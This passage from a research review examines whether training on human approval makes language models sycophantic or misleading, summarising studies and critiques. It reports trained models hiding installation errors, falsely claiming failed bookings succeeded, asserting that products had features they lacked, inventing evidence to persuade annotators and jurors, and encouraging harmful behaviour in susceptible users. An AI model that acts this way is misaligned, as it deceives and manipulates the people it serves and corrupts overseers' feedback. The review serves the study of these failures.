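A different challenge to the preference explanation is that models are often sycophantic before preference training starts. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed this in Claude 2. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. The middle two columns of the table show scores after the model had learned to imitate good responses and after it had also trained on preference pairs. The opinion test measures how often the model sides with the user's stated view, so 50% would be neutral:

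| Test | Model | Pretrained only | After imitation | After preferences | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Echoing opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
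| Personal advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, but its average effect across all nine was close to zero. Imitation had much larger effects, especially on personal advice. For Olmo 3, the biggest rise in echoing opinions came from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which followed the preference stage.

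Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the imitation stage, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference stage. Within preference pairs, though, the chosen responses scored higher on average than the rejected ones, as Shapira and colleagues' theory requires.

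These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the imitation data came from commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training, so the sycophancy could have come from that earlier training, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3's preference labels didn't come from people, so its results don't directly test human preferences. SmolLM3 already echoed users' opinions 91.8% of the time before the preference stage, so the rate had little room to rise. If preference training reliably rewarded honest disagreement, it should also have lowered these scores, but it mostly didn't.

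The stage at which sycophancy appears also depends on how researchers test for it. Another Olmo 3 study, described earlier, found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of the conflict by separating two behaviours in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

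One form of agreement is deference to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model already deferred in this way. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* cites work that detected this deference within a few billion tokens of pretraining. Pretrained models also gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong, which is reasonable, judging by the text they learned from.

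Yao and colleagues measured how far such a claim moved the model as well as whether the answer changed. The answer changes only if the push exceeds the model's lead, which is how strongly it preferred its own answer beforehand. If a pretrained model has a lead of 1 unit of log-odds and the claim pushes it by 2, it changes its answer. If a later version has a lead of 6 and the claim pushes it by 4, it keeps its answer, even though the claim moved it twice as far. Later training multiplied the models' leads by roughly 2 to 20, so a low rate of changed answers can reflect large leads instead of good judgement.

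The other behaviour is dropping an answer when the user objects in the next message. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version dropped them more often, including those trained only by imitation after pretraining. DPO then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage. When the user's reply named a wrong alternative, the later versions switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. Most of them dropped confident answers almost as readily as unsure ones.

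### Grading instructions and user profiles

The instructions for an automatic judge can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each of 20 such rubrics, and with 20 more that rewarded the opposite value.

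After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points, which is modest given that the researchers chose the values they thought most likely to cause sycophancy. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, the gap appeared without any human annotators, so replacing people with a model judge doesn't by itself remove the incentive to agree.

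Information about the user can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. OpenAI had noted that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of someone else made little difference. Putting a long, unrelated conversation about science and programming between the user's profile and the message reduced the increase to about 4 points.

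The profiles described invented people, so a real chatbot's memory could have a larger or smaller effect. The measured effect also varied greatly between models. The same kind of profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus.

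## Whether training on approval teaches models to mislead

A policy can win approval by agreeing with someone only if that person already holds a view. It can also win approval for a wrong answer because the judge, whether an annotator or a user, cannot check it. Training might then make the policy more convincing without making it correct more often.

### Judges who see part of the work

A chatbot may search the web or run commands and show the user only the result. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when judges see only part of what an AI system did. In their model, the judge forms a belief about the hidden part and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then trains the policy to maximise the apparent value of its work. For any policy,

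apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

If the policy that RLHF favours looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, judges must overestimate its work more than the best policy's, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to make its work look as good as it is. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

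In one of their examples, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program, CUDA. If the attempt fails, the agent loses 5 points if the log shows the error and 6 if it hides the error. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either never tried, and loses nothing, or hid a failure. A judge who thinks a hidden failure has probability p therefore expects a loss of 6p points, so hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever p is below 5/6. At p = 1/2, for example, the judge expects a loss of 3 points from a log that doesn't mention CUDA, compared with 5 from one that shows the error, and still rewards hiding.

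A more suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem. When CUDA had only a 10% chance of installing, the agent's best choice was not to try. But a judge with 90% suspicion valued the silent log at −5.4 because it looked dishonest, so training led the agent to attempt the installation openly.

The theory assumes that the judge's beliefs don't adapt to the policy. An ideal judge who knew exactly how the policy behaved would, on average, value its work correctly. Developers could try to correct for what judges can't see. In four simulated cases, training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found the best action three times, once by luck. This method required exact knowledge of those beliefs, and sometimes even unlimited comparisons weren't enough to determine what the judge valued.

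### Human judges with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on people. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

The first task was reading comprehension. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and one to Chatbot Arena votes. Then 35 annotators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the story.

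In the second task, programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. In a pilot, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This rule's correlation with individual annotators was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between annotators.

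Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Annotators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
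| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first experiment, annotators ended up doing worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument about open-access publishing included made-up economic figures, and an annotator accepted it because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

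The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the annotator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer layout let the annotator find the mistake.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. The models' answers were then correct more often, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

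### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this work. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that when they ran its code for the reading task, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published model from before reinforcement learning already answered B 88.5% of the time.

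Chandna and colleagues traced the likely cause to the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens before the training code cut them to fewer than 500. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it classified 86–88% as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

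A made-up case shows why both omissions matter. Suppose a judge approves every right answer and 60% of wrong ones, and a policy is right half the time. Its approval rate is 80%. If the policy makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge approves 80% of them, the rate rises to 90%. If it instead gets 90% of its answers right, the rate rises from 80% to 96%, and more convincing errors would then add only another 2 points. But a policy that isn't given the relevant part of the story can't improve its accuracy this way, and if the reward model isn't given the story either, greater accuracy earns no extra reward.

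Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer Llama model that could handle long texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to focus on correctness and evidence. In the repaired experiment, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the original setup, they had reproduced the pattern in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

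Their training curves instead show a rise from 36% to 70%. The questions have two options, so a starting accuracy well below 50% suggests that some early responses gave no usable answer. Learning the format may therefore explain part of the gain.

The researchers also went back to the shortened stories while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the policy needed the full stories to improve. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions were enough to stop the decline. The team didn't test those two changes separately, and each run took eight large processors about three days.

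### The original authors' reply

In a statement published with an earlier version of the critique in December 2025, Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate a judge who doesn't have time to check a long text. They argued that the model's success at deceiving real annotators was unintended, since they hadn't instructed it to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They also said that cutting off long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

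Studying a judge who can't check the source is reasonable, but the paper presented its training as "standard, innocuous practices" and did not explain that the policy usually lacked the information it needed. Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the omission when they say that the paper never mentions the limited information. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. However, the main text doesn't discuss this, and a reader could easily miss it.

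The critique does not undermine the finding that annotators who had the story in front of them approved more wrong answers after training. It does weaken the explanation that ordinary RLHF caused the increase, because few developers would deliberately train a model to answer questions about text that neither the model nor its reward model could see.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so the repaired experiment doesn't show that people would be fooled less often by a given wrong answer. But higher accuracy would reduce the number of errors that people accept. If annotators still approved 70% of wrong answers, a policy with 72% accuracy would give an answer that was both wrong and approved about 20% of the time, compared with 35% for a policy with 50% accuracy.

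The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the experiment. The reward was also a handwritten rule, not a model of human preferences. The result is good evidence that rewarding programs for passing easy tests can make their errors harder to find, but weaker evidence about preference training in general.

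### Misleading claims when the facts are available

A policy may also mislead people when it has the relevant facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to their truth. It compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, using a simulated shop in which the assistant could see information about products but the shopper saw only prices.

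They focused on the cheapest product and a feature that the shopper had asked for. The table shows how often the Llama 3 assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant hadn't simply lost track of the facts. The researchers also asked each model multiple-choice questions about the features and used the probabilities it gave to the answers as a measure of its beliefs. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

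index = 1 − |correlation between beliefs and claims|

The index is near 0 when a model's claims follow its beliefs and near 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285. A high score could reflect either indifference to the truth or a habit of saying yes to everything, but either would mislead the shopper.

The share of responses with top satisfaction ratings rose to more than 80%. The assistant also paltered more often, meaning it used true statements to give a false impression, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering also became more harmful, lowering the study's score for how well purchases served shoppers by an estimated 0.89, up from 0.49.

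This experiment avoids the main problem with the cut stories, because the assistant often had information showing that the honest answer was no. But the researchers chose cases where the honest answer would disappoint. In a broader test with 100 kinds of assistant, RLHF increased the four kinds of misleading language they measured by only about 8–10%. Another language model graded that test. Human graders often disagreed about what counted as bullshit, though the model matched their majority verdict 70–90% of the time.

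### Simulated users who can be exploited

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Carroll later co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment, in which Carroll and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback can mislead people. In this earlier study, language models played the users and rated a chatbot based on Llama 3. The chatbot learned from those ratings over repeated rounds, each with new simulated users.

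In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it sometimes said the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or questioned whether the user wanted to travel. This is close to the hidden installation error in Lang and colleagues' theory, except that here the user relied on the chatbot's own account of what had happened.

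In another scenario, users were tempted by harmful behaviour, such as drug use. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement and gave the chatbot background information about each user. It learned to encourage the susceptible 2% but still gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

The small size of the group offers little protection because the policy can behave differently with different users. If something in the conversation distinguishes susceptible users, the policy can gain reward from them without losing any from the rest. The background descriptions often made susceptible users easy to recognise by making them sound gullible or dependent, but the researchers found similar results without such explicit clues. A developer who read 100 random conversations would see only about two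 with susceptible users.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. Adding conversations from safety datasets improved some test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

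The study included no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. It shows that training can teach a policy to exploit people who reward harmful answers, if such people exist and the policy can recognise them, but not how common they are. The failed GPT-4o update is evidence that a change involving real user feedback can make a deployed model worse, but not that the model targeted particular people.

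### Later tests of persuasion

Two studies from October 2026 trained models explicitly to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a larger language model as the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutors were rewarded only for how much they raised the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

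Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model raised a sceptical juror's belief in conviction from 10% by an average of 49 percentage points. After training, the average increase was 86 points, and the model's invented claims had risen from about one per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger increases, so the model didn't have to lie to earn reward. But the reward didn't depend on whether the persuasion was honest. Combining guidance on honest methods with a penalty for dishonest ones gave the best results.

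Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. When the researchers asked the models whether the evidence supported claims the models had invented, versions from later in training accepted more of them as true. Training the model to recognise invented claims didn't reliably make its arguments more honest.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured the opinions of 835 people before and after they read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to abolish the penny. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than an earlier version trained on conspiracy websites. Preference training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments then added 0.03, which was not significant.

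Training on human preferences therefore doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive. But the test was limited, because the preference pairs came from the same dataset the model had already imitated, and the model never wrote new arguments for people to judge during training. The study also measured changes in opinion on contested questions, so it can't show whether training made people believe more false claims. No published study seems to have repeated the original test on human annotators with complete stories and a reward model that can process them.

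### When training rewards misleading answers

The evidence that training on approval teaches models to mislead is strongest where whoever supplies the reward can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A user can't see that a booking failed, and a shopper can't see that a product lacks a feature. An annotator can see a whole program but may not find its mistake in ten minutes. When the reward model could read the story, training improved accuracy. Restricting what the judge can see is therefore enough to create an incentive to mislead, but the strength of that incentive also depends on what means the policy has of getting the answer right.

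A policy without the necessary information can't earn approval by being right, so it can only become more convincing or admit that it doesn't know. Developers can often fix this by supplying the information or rewarding the admission. The shop and the booking scenario are harder to fix because the chatbot already had the facts and the honest answer received less approval. The judge would have to discover the truth before giving feedback, or part of the reward would have to come from something other than approval.

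The risk also depends on whose feedback developers use. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Users reveal much more about themselves through their questions and earlier conversations, so a policy trained on their feedback can learn to behave differently with different people. Using annotators gives less protection when they write their own prompts and chat with the model, as Anthropic's did for its helpful and harmless assistant, because their messages can reveal the same kinds of information.

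## Immediate approval compared with later outcomes

The fourth premise is that immediate approval agrees with later benefit. Preference data can rarely test this, because a test needs to measure both what people thought of a response and what happened to them or their work afterwards. To measure later outcomes, some researchers ask people what they intend to do, some check a decision or a piece of work, and a few follow up weeks or months later. Intentions and actions are imperfect evidence of benefit, since someone who intends to apologise may not do so, and an apology doesn't always leave anyone better off.

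### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, affirmed something a user had done or planned to do. They found that the models did so 49% more often than people.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The 49% appears to be the average gap on these two datasets in percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase over zero would be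 meaningless. On a third dataset, of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, the models affirmed the action 47% of the time.

The models rarely said outright that the user was right. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

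The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person the forum had blamed, and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy on each answer, on scales from 1 to 7:

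| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. These letters are closer to real behaviour than ratings are, although writing a letter in an experiment is easier than making a real apology.

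The experiment with real conflicts is the most realistic, but nobody knew who had been at fault, so participants who became surer they were right may not have been misled. The imagined disputes have the forum's verdict as a reference, but the participants had nothing at stake.

Approval was also a poor guide to how much a reply influenced people. Participants thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. A warm tone made no difference to their judgement either.

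### The choice of comparison

In July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the study in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that sycophantic replies had caused the change in people's intentions, but questioned the human baseline. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that forum comments may not reflect real social life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." Meng added that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be harder to use.

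Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had used strangers with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many people treat AI as a neutral outsider. Online crowd workers' judgements gave similar results. They wrote that it is an open question whether friends' judgements would be closer to the models' or further from them.

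This exchange mostly concerns the claim that models affirm users more than people do. The three experiments instead compared a flattering AI reply with a critical one. Their main weakness is that they had no neutral reply, which the researchers left out because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The difference could therefore have arisen because flattery made people more stubborn, because criticism made them more apologetic, or both.

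*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerned feeling right and being willing to apologise, but it suggests that criticism produced some of the earlier effect.

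The comparison with criticism still matters for preference training. If people give lower ratings to criticism that would have led them to apologise, training on those ratings will make such criticism rarer, whichever reply changed their willingness to apologise.

### Weeks and months later

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group used no AI. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do harm.

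Participants found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the other two versions, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to follow its advice, but the study found no measurable benefit outside the conversations. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt no better understood by other people, showed no more intellectual humility and did not differ in emotional well-being. They spent as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. This difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so it is only weak evidence of harm. The lack of benefit counts more directly against the fourth premise.

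In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. Choosing between versions is closer to an annotator's comparison than rating a single reply is, except that these participants were asking about their own lives. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

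Following advice is a stronger sign of approval than rating it highly, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter, such as their health, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the rate was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later, and concluded that the advice had not improved it.

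An immediate benefit can also fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares an AI that tried to build a relationship with the user with one that avoided doing so. The first put people in a better mood, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank with repeated use. A month of conversations did not improve psychosocial health. Ratings collected only after the first conversation would have reflected the better mood but not its later decline.

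*Living with AI Companions* (2026) is the only one of these studies to follow people for about a year. It surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, at the start and end of that period. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because these people had less contact with other humans. But participants chose to use the service themselves, and people may turn to a chatbot because their lives are getting worse. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which helps only if their model of who dropped out is right.

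People's approval of advice sometimes has no visible connection with what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants judged the chatbots to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. Their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

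### When flattery lowers trust

People don't always like flattery. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) had participants answer factual questions with help from either the standard version of ChatGPT or one designed to be sycophantic. Those with the sycophantic version reported trusting it less and relied on it less. Participants could check the facts, which is usually not possible with advice about a quarrel.

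Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated praise from agreement. Their 224 participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either praised them or stayed neutral in tone, and either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a 7-point scale:

| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
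| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement seemed sincere only when it came without praise, and participants placed more trust in the chatbots that seemed more authentic. The differences were modest, and the study covered a single topic on which opinions were evenly divided. If the pattern holds more widely, raters would penalise obvious flattery but reward agreement in a neutral tone, which is harder to notice. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic and critical AIs as equally objective, and sycophancy affected people more when they saw the AI as objective.

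### Programmers' preferences and productivity

Outcomes are more objective in programming, because researchers can time the work and run the finished code. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some worked alone, some had an assistant that completed their code as they typed, and others could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers used private tests to check whether each solution worked.

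The researchers compared the time taken with three signs of approval: how often programmers accepted a suggested completion, how often they copied code from a chat message, and how helpful they found the assistant on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who worked alone took an average of 400 seconds per task. The times and helpfulness ratings in the table combine both kinds of assistant:

| Model | Change in time per task | Completions accepted | Chat messages copied from | Helpfulness |
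|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. This is mainly because CodeLlama-34b came last on every sign of approval but seemed to save a lot of time. Chat users with the 34b model finished tasks about 23% faster than those with the 7b model. Programmers complained that the 34b model's completions often ignored the surrounding code. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds, twice as long as the others, which annoyed people but didn't measurably slow their work.

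However, three models are too few to measure a correlation well, and several of the gaps between them could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 ranked first of the three on all four measures, including both approval and speed. The researchers later added GPT-4o, only as a chatbot. It received the highest helpfulness rating, 6.9, but its users were not significantly faster than those who chatted with GPT-3.5. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

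The study also suggests that whether programmers keep accepted code is a better proxy than whether they accept it. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to look at it properly, then delete it. Accepted code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained in place after 15, 30 and 60 seconds more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings. A company could log this as easily as acceptance. But a minute is short, since a bug may not surface for months. The models are also old, so the times don't carry over to current assistants, which often complete whole tasks by themselves.

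### Votes on real answers

Many websites measure engagement, such as clicks, votes and return visits, instead of asking people what they like. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes, then asked language models to write an answer for each level.

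When aiming for more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the real sites, answers with more votes had more emotion and more memorable wording, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes. A formula fitted to the models' own answers did not usefully predict real votes, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.04 across the four model families.

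The researchers then had the models cut or rewrite passages that over-explained. Human judges preferred the revised answers to real ones 67.4% of the time, even though they more often recognised the real ones as human. Stated preferences and website votes may therefore measure different things, but testing this properly would require posting the revised answers and counting their votes.

This study mainly compares real votes with what language models treat as engaging, not with what people say they prefer. The comparison matters for preference training because developers now use language models as judges, and a judge with the same tendencies could reward reasoning that readers don't want. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because a vote is also a form of immediate approval, and dull reasoning may serve a reader with chest pain better than a moving story.

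### Learning from results

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users stop approving of a bad adviser after its advice has failed them a few times. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

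When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. Participants knew the study involved some deception, so they had more reason to be suspicious than most users. Flattery was the assistants' strategy most strongly associated with success.

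Experience can therefore teach people to approve of accurate advice, but only if they find out soon enough whether the advice was right. A programmer whose code crashes finds out at once, while someone who follows advice not to apologise to a friend may never learn what an apology would have done.

### Judging with hindsight

Some of the researchers behind *Machine Bullshit*, the study of a simulated shop, had already tried to build this delay into training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating is partly a forecast. The user estimates how well things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that estimate. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, asks for the rating later:

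1. A chatbot talks to a simulated customer, who decides whether to buy one of three products.
2. A separate language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has the resolution they wanted.
3. A judge, who now knows the outcome, compares two such interactions.
4. The chatbot trains on these comparisons, with either DPO or a separate reward model.

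The researchers scored the true outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought lacked the feature they needed. If it had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. If a customer needs an 8K television and none of the three is 8K, an honest chatbot leads them to buy nothing, for a score of 0. A chatbot that falsely claims the cheapest one is 8K may get a high rating at the end of the conversation, when the customer expects a score of 1, but it looks worse than the honest chatbot once the television arrives and the score turns out to be −1.

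In simulation, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the true outcome fell below zero. With hindsight, both rose. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
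|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not show which chatbot helped people and which left them worse off. People who gave higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained with hindsight also tended to have better outcomes, but ratings and outcomes were not significantly correlated for the other chatbot. How well approval tracks benefit therefore depends partly on the model being rated.

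These results depend heavily on simulation. A larger Llama model simulated the customers, the judges and the world during training, so even the "immediate feedback" version was trained on an AI's ratings. The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate because the researchers had a table of every product's features. The human participants saw true outcomes, but the shop was imaginary, so they could learn whether a television had the right resolution but not whether they would be glad to own it a year later.

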